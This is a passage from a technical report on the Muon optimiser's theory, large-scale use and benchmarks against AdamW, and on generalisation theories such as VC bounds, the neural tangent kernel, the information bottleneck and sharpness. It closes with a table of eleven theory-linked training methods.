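The singular values never settle at 1, because Jordan chose coefficients that raise small values quickly. He found that final values anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried ten rounds instead of five, which made the result more accurate but did not improve the model. Very weak directions stay weak. For example, a singular value that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05 after five rounds.

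Muon applies the iteration to a running sum of gradients, M ← 0.95M + G, rather than to the latest gradient alone. Consistent signals build up in the sum while noise partly cancels, so the iteration amplifies less noise in the weak directions. Muon also needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one running sum for each weight, while Adam keeps two running averages.

For a layer of width m and a batch of B tokens, five rounds add at most 5m/B to the arithmetic of a training step. Jordan calculated that this would be 0.5 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, which is 16,384 units wide and trained on batches of 16 million tokens. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a distributed alternative, objects that this figure assumes no duplicated work. In runs of that size, engineers split each matrix across many chips, and with the version of Muon available at the time, the chips repeated one another's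 calculations. Software has since improved, and NVIDIA reports a very small loss of training speed compared with AdamW on a trillion-parameter model spread over 256 GPUs, though it was measuring its own software on its own chips.

### Where the idea came from

In 1998 Shun-ichi Amari proposed the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. Computing the natural gradient exactly takes a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC, a 2015 method by Martens and Grosse, approximates this matrix with two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

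Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer published in 2018, also keeps two matrices for each layer. L is a running sum of GGᵀ, R is a running sum of GᵀG, and the update is

W ← W − η × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

Shampoo came from convex optimisation theory, and later researchers interpreted it as an approximate way of using curvature. Bernstein and Newhouse gave a simpler interpretation. If L and R contain only the current gradient, each divides the gradient's singular values s by √s, so together they turn every singular value into 1 and the update is UVᵀ. Muon is close to a version of Shampoo that uses past gradients only through momentum and computes the update with less computation.

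The update itself had already appeared in two methods that did not catch on. In 2015 Carlson and colleagues derived it from upper bounds on the loss and used it to train restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network. In 2022 Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalised gradients in the same way for ordinary networks, but applied momentum afterwards. In their best setup, well-tuned gradient descent with momentum did better than their method.

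A separate line of work came from muP. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, asked how large a weight matrix and its updates should be if every layer is to keep learning features at any width. If each activation is about 1 in size, a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs turns a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out. Its spectral norm should therefore be about

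√(n_out/n_in)

and so should the spectral norm of each update, so that the features also change by about 1. Yang and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to muP.

The spectral norm is a good measure of an update's size because gradients line up with the inputs that produced them. The update from a single example is the outer product of an output gradient and the input h, so when the same input appears again, the layer's output changes by exactly ‖ΔW‖ × ‖h‖, the most that the spectral norm allows. The spectral condition also explains muP's 1/n learning rate under Adam, because an Adam update from one example has a spectral norm of ηn in a layer of width n. Muon's update, ηUVᵀ, has a spectral norm of η at any width, so its learning rate should not need to change with width in square layers.

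### Theory and the speedrun

Jordan developed Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest where competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. Bernstein and Newhouse had sent him their September 2024 paper, whose appendix recommends Newton–Schulz for this kind of update, and Bernstein had been posting about steepest descent under the spectral norm for several months. Jordan announced the optimiser on 4 October, and on 15 October it improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35.

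Muon's central operation and a practical way to compute it came from theory, but nearly everything else came from experiments. Jordan and his collaborators found by trial that momentum should come before orthogonalisation, that a look-ahead form of momentum works slightly better, and that Muon should treat the query, key and value matrices in attention separately. They also found that AdamW should still train the embeddings and the output layer. There is a theoretical reason to treat embeddings differently, since each input selects a single column, but Jordan could find none for the output layer.

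The contest also provided unusually good evidence for Muon. Each Muon step takes slightly longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have set a new record by switching back. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon. But the models were small and the runs lasted minutes, so the contest couldn't show whether Muon would help in a run of several months.

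AI agents have since tried a related contest, in which they could change the optimiser, schedule, starting weights and some other settings. According to Prime Intellect, the company that ran the experiment, the agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours to cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. They were good at sweeping settings and combining methods, and they improved by 2 per cent on a record that people had already worked hard on. The failure of the 2022 version is better evidence about whether search alone could have found Muon, because it shows that someone could have the right operation and still drop it over a detail that a few small experiments would have fixed.

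### Moonlight and Kimi K2

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI published the first large test of Muon in February 2025. They initially found that its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they were too large for the 16-bit numbers used in training to represent accurately. Jordan's version had no weight decay. When they added it, an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens finished with a lower loss than with either AdamW or the original Muon.

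Liu's team also scaled Muon's updates to match the size of AdamW's, so engineers can reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, UVᵀ has min(A, B) singular values of 1, so the squares of its entries add up to min(A, B). Spread evenly over A × B entries, this gives a typical entry size of 1/√max(A, B), or 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. AdamW's typical entry size is between 0.2 and 0.4 before the learning rate is applied. Multiplying Muon's update by 0.2√max(A, B) raises its typical entry size to 0.2.

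This rule is convenient, but it doesn't follow the spectral condition. PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library, now includes Muon and documents three ways to scale the update:

| Scale factor | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan: √max(1, A/B) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moonshot: 0.2√max(A, B) | 12.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Bernstein: √(A/B) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a model becomes four times wider, Jordan's and Bernstein's factors stay the same but Moonshot's doubles, so by the spectral condition the learning rate used with Moonshot's factor should be halved. Engineers who reuse AdamW's learning rates usually lower them for larger models anyway. Weight decay probably also makes the choice of factor less important. If the balance van Laarhoven described also holds for Muon, doubling every update eventually doubles the weights, so the relative change at each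 step returns to what it was. PyTorch uses Jordan's factor by default.

Liu and colleagues fitted scaling laws to runs with each optimiser and concluded that Muon needs only about 52 per cent of AdamW's training computation to reach the same loss. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning with Muon, notes that Moonshot found the optimiser only on par with AdamW when fine-tuning a public model. This may be partly because the model was pretrained with a different optimiser.

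*Kimi K2* (2025), published five months after Moonlight, is Moonshot's technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. Moonshot had tested plain Muon on a smaller model with 53 billion parameters, and the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that large often make the loss jump or training diverge. Moonshot saw this problem more often with Muon than with AdamW.

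The usual way to keep attention scores from growing too large is to normalise the queries and keys, but Kimi K2's attention layers never compute the full keys during inference. Its training instead used a method called QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights. If the largest score S in an attention head exceeds 100 during a step, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S) afterwards. A score of 400 would halve both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. Only a few heads needed this, so the rule acts on each head separately.

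With this addition, which Moonshot calls MuonClip, the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss. The largest scores stayed at the limit of 100 at first and fell below it after about 30 per cent of the run. Kimi K2 is strong evidence that Muon can be stable at very large scale, but weaker evidence that Muon saves computation, because the report relies on the Moonlight experiments for the comparison with AdamW.

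Muon was also used to train GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from 2025, and NVIDIA supports it in Megatron, its software for large training runs. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (September 2026) describes Muon as increasingly common in pretraining. The developers of the leading closed models rarely name their optimisers, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the largest runs use Muon.

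### Against a well-tuned AdamW

Researchers have claimed that many optimisers beat Adam, but engineers have adopted very few of them. A common reason is that the inventors tuned their own method and used standard settings for Adam. AlgoPerf, a competition that measures how quickly algorithms train a set of networks on the same hardware, is meant to prevent this. In 2024, a variant of Shampoo won the track that allows some tuning for each task, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the track that allows none. Muon did not exist yet, but Shampoo's win showed that a method built on whole matrices could train networks faster despite its extra computation.

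*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), part of the Marin project, is the most careful comparison of optimisers for language models. It compares AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The main tests used 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. A 2022 scaling study found that a ratio of 20 makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

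For the smaller models, Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss noticeably, and repeating until nothing helped. They then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for larger models. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from GPT-3, but raising the learning rate alone made AdamW about twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as those claimed for several new optimisers. Using the same settings for every optimiser is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar method that uses only the signs of the update.

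Speed was measured by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and reading off how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and the other matrix-based methods reached that figure only on the smallest model. Their speed-up fell to about 1.3 times on the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer did better on benchmarks, with an average score of 66.98 after 193 billion tokens, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. Muon also had no clear advantage over NAdamW, a version of Adam with look-ahead momentum. Since the comparison counts tokens and a matrix-based step can take up to 10 per cent longer, a 1.1-times speed-up could almost disappear when measured in training time.

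Muon was the best optimiser when data was relatively scarce, but at 160 or more tokens per parameter it usually fell behind Soap, a relative of Shampoo that keeps running averages of curvature-like information. Even so, on models of up to 520 million parameters, Muon's lead over AdamW grew with the amount of data. Liu and colleagues' figure of 52 per cent comes from runs with roughly the most efficient ratio of data to parameters, so it doesn't cover longer training. Wen's group also found that Muon's best learning rate changed with the size of the model and the amount of data. Under the spectral condition, the best learning rate shouldn't change with width, but the condition doesn't cover the effect of data.

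Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but later tests on larger models don't support this forecast. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the two on a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter one trained on 1 trillion. The 30-billion-parameter run used more than 30 times as much computation as Wen's largest. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models at the ordinary batch size. With larger batches, Muon continued to improve and AdamW did not. These models differ a lot from Wen's, and matching AdamW on benchmarks is a much weaker claim than halving the computation. Still, if Muon's advantage were about to disappear at 7 billion parameters, we would not expect to see it in models this large.

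Batch size may explain much of the disagreement. A 2025 comparison by Semenov and colleagues found that Muon lost to two improved versions of Adam, and Wen's group attributes this largely to the comparison's small batches of at most 100,000 tokens. In Wen's own tests, batches had at least 400,000 tokens and Muon won modestly. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, batches grew to 50 or 75 million tokens in some pretraining runs. Larger batches likely help Muon in part by reducing noise in the gradient. Muon makes the gradient's weak directions as strong as the others, which does little good if those directions are mostly noise. If this is right, Muon would be most useful to developers who spread a run over many thousands of chips, and academic tests with small batches would understate its value.

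New variants of Muon are also hard to compare fairly. *MUON+* (2026) adds another normalisation step to the update and reports a lower loss than Muon at every size tested, on two kinds of language model. The experiments on GPT-style models tried the same five learning rates for both methods at every size except the largest. This is fairer than much earlier work, but the other settings were not tuned, and Wen and colleagues found that one poorly chosen setting can reverse the ranking of two optimisers.

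### Competing explanations

Bernstein and Newhouse explain Muon geometrically, arguing that the spectral norm is the right way to measure a step, so the steepest step under that norm should work best. The link to muP supports this by giving an independent reason to control the spectral norm of updates. But the argument would favour an exact UVᵀ over an approximate one, whereas in practice singular values of 0.7 are good enough.

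A second explanation is that Muon learns rare things faster. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyses a simple model that memorises facts, some much more common than others. If each fact has its own direction in the weights, a fact that appears 100 times less often has a gradient about 100 times smaller, and gradient descent takes about 100 times as long to learn it. Muon makes progress on all the facts at the same rate. Experiments on artificial data with very uneven categories and on small Llama-style language models agreed with the analysis. The explanation also fits the 2-by-2 example, where one step gains almost nothing and the benefit has to come from the weak direction. The paper describes the theory behind Muon as largely obscure.

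The third account is based on curvature. Wen's group found that the matrix-based optimisers all gave similar gains on small models despite their very different update rules, so Muon's particular norm may not be essential. They conjecture that Soap overtakes Muon on long runs because it keeps information about how gradients have varied in different directions, which Muon mostly discards. If so, much of the benefit comes from approximating curvature, as people had long believed about Shampoo.

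Stability also works differently under Muon. In the one-weight example, gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2/a. For a single weight, UVᵀ is the sign of the gradient, so without momentum every step has length η whatever the curvature. The weight moves towards zero and then jumps back and forth within η of zero, without diverging or settling. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* argues that researchers therefore can't infer how Muon behaves at high learning rates from what they know about gradient descent.

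A result from May 2026 challenges the geometric account more directly. Backlist (2026), a daily selection of posts from X, includes one reporting that an optimiser called Kaon matches Muon without relying on a particular geometry. The post suggests that Muon's advantage may instead come from its best step size staying stable, which lets it use a more effective learning rate throughout training. A short post is weak evidence, and the claim needs a test in which both optimisers are tuned as carefully as Wen's group tuned AdamW.

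## Theories that produced little or no training method

Judging how often theory leads to practical training methods requires also counting the theories that gave engineers little or nothing to use. These include some of the most studied ideas in the field. Most were developed to explain generalisation, which means doing well on examples outside the training data.

### A bound on the test error

Classical learning theory tries to limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Its results have the form

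test error ≤ training error + complexity term

The complexity term grows with the variety of functions a type of model can represent and shrinks as the training data grows. A common measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. For large networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights p, and with n training examples the complexity term is about √(p/n). For a network with 1.65 million weights trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the term is about 5.7, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

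Networks of that size did generalise, so theorists looked for a better measure of complexity. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a forum post whose author also wrote *Quick Paper Review*, describes "cautious optimism" in early 2016 that someone would find the sense in which trained networks are simple. Such a measure could have provided guarantees for safety-critical systems and helped engineers design better models.

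### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the training images with random ones. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "lorry", so there was nothing to learn except the list itself. They kept the same networks and training settings. These are their results on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or random cropping of the images:

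| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

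CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Memorising random labels on this dataset took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned random labels for over a million images with 95.20 per cent accuracy.

The experiment closely matches the definition of another standard measure, Rademacher complexity. For a model h with outputs of 1 or −1, and random labels σ that are also 1 or −1, it is the average over random labels of

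the largest possible value of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n

If the network can fit any labels, every product of a random label and the network's output is 1, so the Rademacher complexity is also 1. The bound then allows any test error.

Uniform stability failed as an explanation for a similar reason. It measures how much a trained model can change when one example is replaced. This measure doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random, so it can't explain why the same network generalises with true labels but not with random ones. Weight decay and random cropping raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so they don't explain most of its ability to generalise either.

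Zhang and colleagues had ruled out measures that ignore the data. A reader of the forum post objected that theorists already had tools that avoid this problem, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on the solution that training finds. On this view, gradient descent prefers simple solutions when the labels allow them, and theorists only had to find the right measure of simplicity. Many looked for one, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that their work greatly improved understanding but had not produced a satisfactory explanation.

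### Bounds that grow with the data

More training data normally lowers the test error, so a useful generalization bound should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with a five-layer network trained with a batch size of 1. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, with 16 times as much data, the error would be about a third as large and the bounds more than six times as large.

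The generalization bounds depended on the size of the trained weights and their distance from their starting values, and both grew with the amount of training data. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but this growth made it hard to argue that they were too loose only by a constant factor.

Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that the underlying method, uniform convergence, can fail completely. Uniform convergence requires training error and test error to be close for every model in a set at once. They took the smallest reasonable set, containing only models that gradient descent would find and whose test error is at most ε. In their examples, for nearly every training set, one of these models does well on new data but gets almost all of the training data wrong. A uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error therefore can't be smaller than about 1 − ε, even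 though the model that was actually trained does well on new data.

The proof covers a linear classifier and two kinds of wide network. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and nobody has proved that every useful bound must fail for ordinary networks. The theorem is therefore narrower than a follow-up forum post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, suggests when it calls the result the final nail in the coffin for this line of work.

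### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

A complexity measure could still be useful without a proof if it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalize. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. In the main experiment, they varied seven hyperparameters over three values each, giving 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, so that a measure could not predict generalization just by tracking that loss.

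Each measure received an overall score from −1 to 1 for how well its ranking of the networks matched their ranking by generalisation gap (test error minus training error). A controlled score averaged the results of comparisons between networks that differed in only one hyperparameter. The control matters because a measure that detects only depth would score 0.36 overall but 0.11 on the controlled score.

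| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' spectral norms, with distance from the start | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Path norm (adds up the weights along every path through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
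| True gap with a random error of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral measure came from a proven bound, but it ranked networks in roughly the wrong order. Spectral norms were much more useful in muP and Muon, which use them to control the size of updates rather than to predict test error.

Sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, did best. But by the controlled score, even the best version was about as informative as knowing the true gap to within 2 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images measures an error rate of 15 per cent with a standard error of less than 0.4 points, so an engineer who can hold back some data for testing has little reason to use any of these measures. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest to find better measures. The contest was also meant to interest people who automate network design, but measures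 of this kind have not become a standard way to choose training settings.

The measures can also change greatly with the choice of optimiser or learning rate, even when test error does not. *Position* reports that for a residual network on pictures of clothing, the path norm was around 100,000 with one optimiser and around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. It was large again when Adam's learning rate was ten times lower. The test error barely changed. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the chance that random weights happen to fit the training data, tracked the difficulty of several datasets well. But it does not depend on the optimiser or learning rate, so it can't help choose them.

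Generalization bounds can still certify a finished model. Some researchers have obtained bounds well below 1 by training the network to make the bound small, usually for a compressed or deliberately noisy version of it. This theory is less needed for pretraining language models, because pretraining uses most of the text only once or a few times and the gap between training and test loss is usually small.

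### The neural tangent kernel in practice

The neural tangent kernel gave theorists exact equations for the training of a very wide network, which generalisation bounds had not provided. It also offered a possible new method: computing the kernel for an architecture and solving for the infinitely wide network directly, without choosing a learning rate or running gradient descent.

In 2019 Arora and colleagues showed how to compute the neural tangent kernel exactly for convolutional networks and tested it on CIFAR-10. It did very well for a kernel method, but the corresponding trained networks were clearly more accurate. The kernel did worse because its features are fixed before training, the same limitation that led to muP. Simon and colleagues note that models with frozen features often need far more data than theory predicts that networks that learn their own features would need.

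Exact kernel regression would also have required more computation to produce a worse model. It uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of training examples, so the matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. It has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet.

The kernel turned out to be more useful for studying trained networks. Since K(x, x′) describes how much training on x′ changes the output for x, it can help trace an output back to the examples that influenced it. In 2023 Park and colleagues developed TRAK, which does this using gradients from a trained network, compressed to make the calculation practical. The trained network has already learned its features, so freezing them at that point does less harm than freezing them at the start. Fine-tuning may be another suitable use, because there is recent evidence that language models stay close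 to this linear approximation during fine-tuning.

### The information bottleneck

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that networks generalise by forgetting. They described each layer by two quantities, how much information its activations T carry about the input X and how much they carry about the correct label Y. A good layer should make

I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

small, where I is mutual information, measured in bits, and β sets how much accuracy matters compared with compression. In small networks, they found that training first increased both quantities. Then came a longer phase in which information about the input fell, which they attributed to the noise in gradient descent and credited with good generalisation. If this were true in general, engineers could have monitored compression during training and chosen settings that encouraged it.

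The information is difficult to measure. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and each produces a different activation, the layer carries the full 12 bits about the input, however close together the activations are. To get a smaller number, researchers sort activations into bins and treat all the values in a bin as equal. The result depends on the nonlinear function. With a weight of 1, a tanh unit turns inputs of 0.5 and 1 into 0.46 and 0.76, which are easy to tell apart. With a weight of 10, it turns them into 0.9999 and 1.0000, which fall into the same bin. A ReLU unit with the larger weight gives 5 and 10, which are still easy to tell apart.

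In 2018 Saxe and colleagues showed that much of the compression reported in support of the information bottleneck theory was due to the choice of activation function. As weights grew during training, tanh networks appeared to compress their inputs, but ReLU networks generally did not, yet could generalise just as well. Compression also appeared when gradient descent used all the data at every step, so noise from random batches could not be its cause. These counterexamples refuted the theory's claim that networks need a compression phase to generalise, though they don't rule out every link between compression and learning.

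In 2016 Alemi and colleagues based a training method on the same trade-off, adding a penalty to the loss that limits how much information a layer passes on. Researchers have used it, but it did not become a standard part of training large networks. Simon and colleagues still expect some theory of learning as compression to hold, but say it needs to explain how the architecture and training process produce the compression.

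### Flat minima and sharpness-aware minimisation

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better, and the idea has produced a method that some engineers use. If the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, the solution doesn't depend on getting every weight exactly right, so it may be less closely fitted to quirks of the training data. The idea became popular again around 2016, when Keskar and colleagues found that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

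Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each step computes the gradient g, moves a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then applies this second gradient to the original weights:

e = ρ × g / ‖g‖

w ← w − η × (gradient at w + e)

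For the one-weight loss ½aw² with w positive, the ordinary gradient is aw and the SAM gradient is a(w + ρ), so SAM adds a push of aρ, which is stronger where the curvature a is higher. Moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 if a = 100 but by 0.005 if a = 1.

SAM typically improves accuracy on image tasks, and Brock and colleagues used it for some of their largest NFNets. But each step needs two gradients, and the second can't start until the first is finished. In its basic form, SAM therefore takes roughly twice as long per step, so a fair comparison should let the ordinary optimiser train for twice as many steps.

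It's also uncertain whether flatness is why SAM works. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues pointed out that a network's sharpness can change without changing what the network computes. For example, suppose the network f(x) = vux, with weights u and v, has the loss ½(vu − 1)². At any minimum, vu = 1 and the sharpness, measured as the largest curvature, is u² + v². The sharpness is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1, but both networks give the same output for every input, so they must generalise equally well.

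Adjusting for the size of the weights reduces this problem, and it improved the sharpness scores in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Still, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes the two original bounds combining sharpness with weight size, which scored 0.36 and 0.40, as having limited explanatory power. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adjusted versions of sharpness on more recent networks, mainly transformers, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation overall. It correlated with settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. If this is right, SAM can still be a good method, but the theory does not explain well when to use it.

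SAM has not become a standard part of language-model pretraining. For example, SmolLM3 used AdamW and Kimi K2 used MuonClip. SAM's main benefit is a smaller gap between training and test performance, which matters less when a model rarely sees the same text twice. SAM also doubles the compute for each step, which is hard to justify in a run that already costs millions of dollars.

### The edge of stability

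Gradient descent also controls sharpness without SAM. At the edge of stability, which Cohen and colleagues described in 2021, sharpness hovers near 2/η in full-batch training, where η is the learning rate. Sharpness settles near 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and near 20 at 0.1. A real network usually keeps learning at this limit because the curvature of its loss can change.

The reason takes one more term of algebra. Suppose the weights jump back and forth along the sharpest direction u, so that they are at w + δu, with δ positive on one step and negative on the next. If S is the sharpness, then the gradient at that point is approximately

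∇L + δSu + ½δ²∇S

The middle term changes sign at each step and averages out, but the last term doesn't because δ² is always positive. On average, the weights move as if gradient descent were lowering the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. When S rises above 2/η, the jumps get larger, which strengthens the penalty and brings the sharpness back down. Damian and colleagues developed this account in 2022.

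In 2025 Cohen and colleagues derived equations called central flows, which replace an optimiser's zigzag path with a smooth one whose sharpness penalty is just strong enough to keep training stable. The equations closely match the measured paths of realistic networks for several optimisers, as long as each step uses all the data. According to Simon and colleagues, the field now has a mathematical understanding of the learning rate in full-batch gradient descent.

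The theory of central flows is one of the most accurate in the field, but it has not led to a standard recipe. It explains how a larger learning rate changes the path of training, but not which learning rate gives the best model, which is what an engineer needs to know. In the two-weight network, for example, η = 0.05 limits sharpness to 40, so training can stay at u = v = 1 but not at u = 10 and v = 0.1, even though both give the same function. Nobody yet knows why lower sharpness improves generalisation in some cases. Large models also train on random batches, and the theory has not been fully extended to that case. For now it is most useful for diagnosis, as when Noci and colleagues measured sharpness to study why learning rates transfer under muP.

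### Whether the failures redirected research

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, an introduction to a series of forum posts, argues that classical theory uses the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. The examples in this report partly support this. Uniform convergence fails because it has to cover the worst model in a set, and the neural tangent kernel fails because it keeps the features fixed. But the bounds behind learning-rate schedules are also worst-case results, and they still helped choose settings even though they assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Those bounds include the learning rate at every step, so an engineer can vary the schedule and see how the bound changes. Most generalisation bounds instead depend on properties of the trained weights, which engineers don't set directly.

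Defenders of these theories reply that failures can redirect research, an argument that is most convincing for the neural tangent kernel. *Want to understand the average size of hidden representations?*, a chapter of an online guide for new theorists, describes the kernel's lack of feature learning as the first clue that another infinite-width limit was needed. The search for one led to muP, though the kernel was not solely responsible, because the mean-field limit for networks with one hidden layer appeared in the same year as the kernel.

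The random-label experiment also redirected research towards how gradient descent selects among the many solutions that fit the data. That work has produced better explanations in simple models, but no widely used training recipe comparable to muP. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* still favors much more theoretical research, but argues that any new theory claiming to explain large parts of deep learning should offer either a clear insight that the classical approach lacked or strong experimental results.

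## How often theory paid off, how quickly and by how much

Theory came before the training method in about half of the best-known cases. Only a few of those methods are widely used, and their measured gains are small compared with the overall pace of improvement in language models. That comparison understates the value of some of them, because a method can reduce tuning or prevent a failed run without making a successful run faster.

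### Eleven methods compared

The table covers eleven methods with some connection to theory. A "large run" trained a model for use or to compete with the best models of its time, not just to test the method. The first lag is the time from theory to recipe, and the second is the time from recipe to large run.

| Method | Theory | Recipe | First documented large run | Lags | Which came first | Measured gain | Would experiment alone have found it? |
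|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights for ReLU | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 (19-layer image network) | None; none | Theory | A 30-layer network trains instead of stalling | Probably, but later |
| muP | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 (Cerebras-GPT) | 1–2 years; 1 year | Theory | Tuning for 7% of the cost of the full run | Learning rates yes, the full set of rules less likely |
| Batch size from gradient noise | 2018 | 2018 | 2020 (GPT-3) | None; under 2 years | Theory | Within a factor of ten on most early tasks, far too low for later language models | Yes |
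| Muon | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 (Moonlight) | 1 month; 4 months | Theory for the update, experiment for the rest | 1.1–1.4 times faster in careful tests, about 2 times in Moonshot's | Uncertain |
| Schedule-Free training | Classical | 2024 | – | Long; – | Theory | Won one track of a 2024 competition | Less likely |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 1997 | 2020 | 2021 (NFNets) | 23 years; 1 year | Theory | Better image accuracy for twice the compute per step | Possibly |
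| Residual networks without normalisation | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 (NFNets) | None; 1 year | Practice | Putting normalisation back slows training by 20–40% | Possibly |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 (DeepSeek-V4) | None; under 6 months | Practice | 0.9 benchmark points, and far less amplification | Possibly, after failed runs |
| Normalising before each block | 2020 | By 2019 | 2019 (GPT-2) | Recipe first | Practice | Training without warm-up | Yes |
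| Higher learning rates for larger batches | 2017, 2022 for Adam | 2014, 2020 for Adam | 2017 (ImageNet in an hour) | Recipe first | Practice | 29 hours cut to 1 on 32 times as many GPUs | Yes |
| Linear learning-rate decay | 2023 | Long before | Before 2023 | Recipe first | Practice | Better overall than cosine in one group's tests | Yes |

The answers in the last column are certain only for the bottom three rows, where engineers already had the recipe. The others are judgements. The muP answer is split because a law fitted to a single learning rate would miss the separate rule for the embeddings. The Muon answer is uncertain because a 2022 version failed.

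### What the theory contributed

Theory led to the first six methods in the table, but its contribution ranged from nearly all of the formula for starting weights to little more than Muon's central operation.

Theory mainly justified three things engineers were already doing: normalising before the block, using larger learning rates for larger batches, and decaying the learning rate linearly. It was still somewhat useful, for example in adapting Adam's running averages to larger batches and converting peak learning rates between schedules.

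Researchers used theory to repair or extend two methods that had come from experiment. De and Smith's explanation of batch normalisation led to networks that performed competitively without it, and Xie and colleagues' analysis of hyper-connections led to a more stable version of them.

Nearly all of these recipes control the size of something, such as a signal, an update or the noise in a gradient. A reader who replied to *Quick Paper Review* made a similar point about the field's successes in general, calling them coarse results that have more to do with signal processing than with structured computation. The reader compared them to the fact that each neuron that fires in a brain must set off about one other on average, or activity dies out or turns into a seizure. Algebra works well on this kind of problem because a simple formula describes how a small error compounds over a hundred layers.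 Engineers had no comparable theory to lead them to use attention or to help them choose which text to train on.

### How long it took

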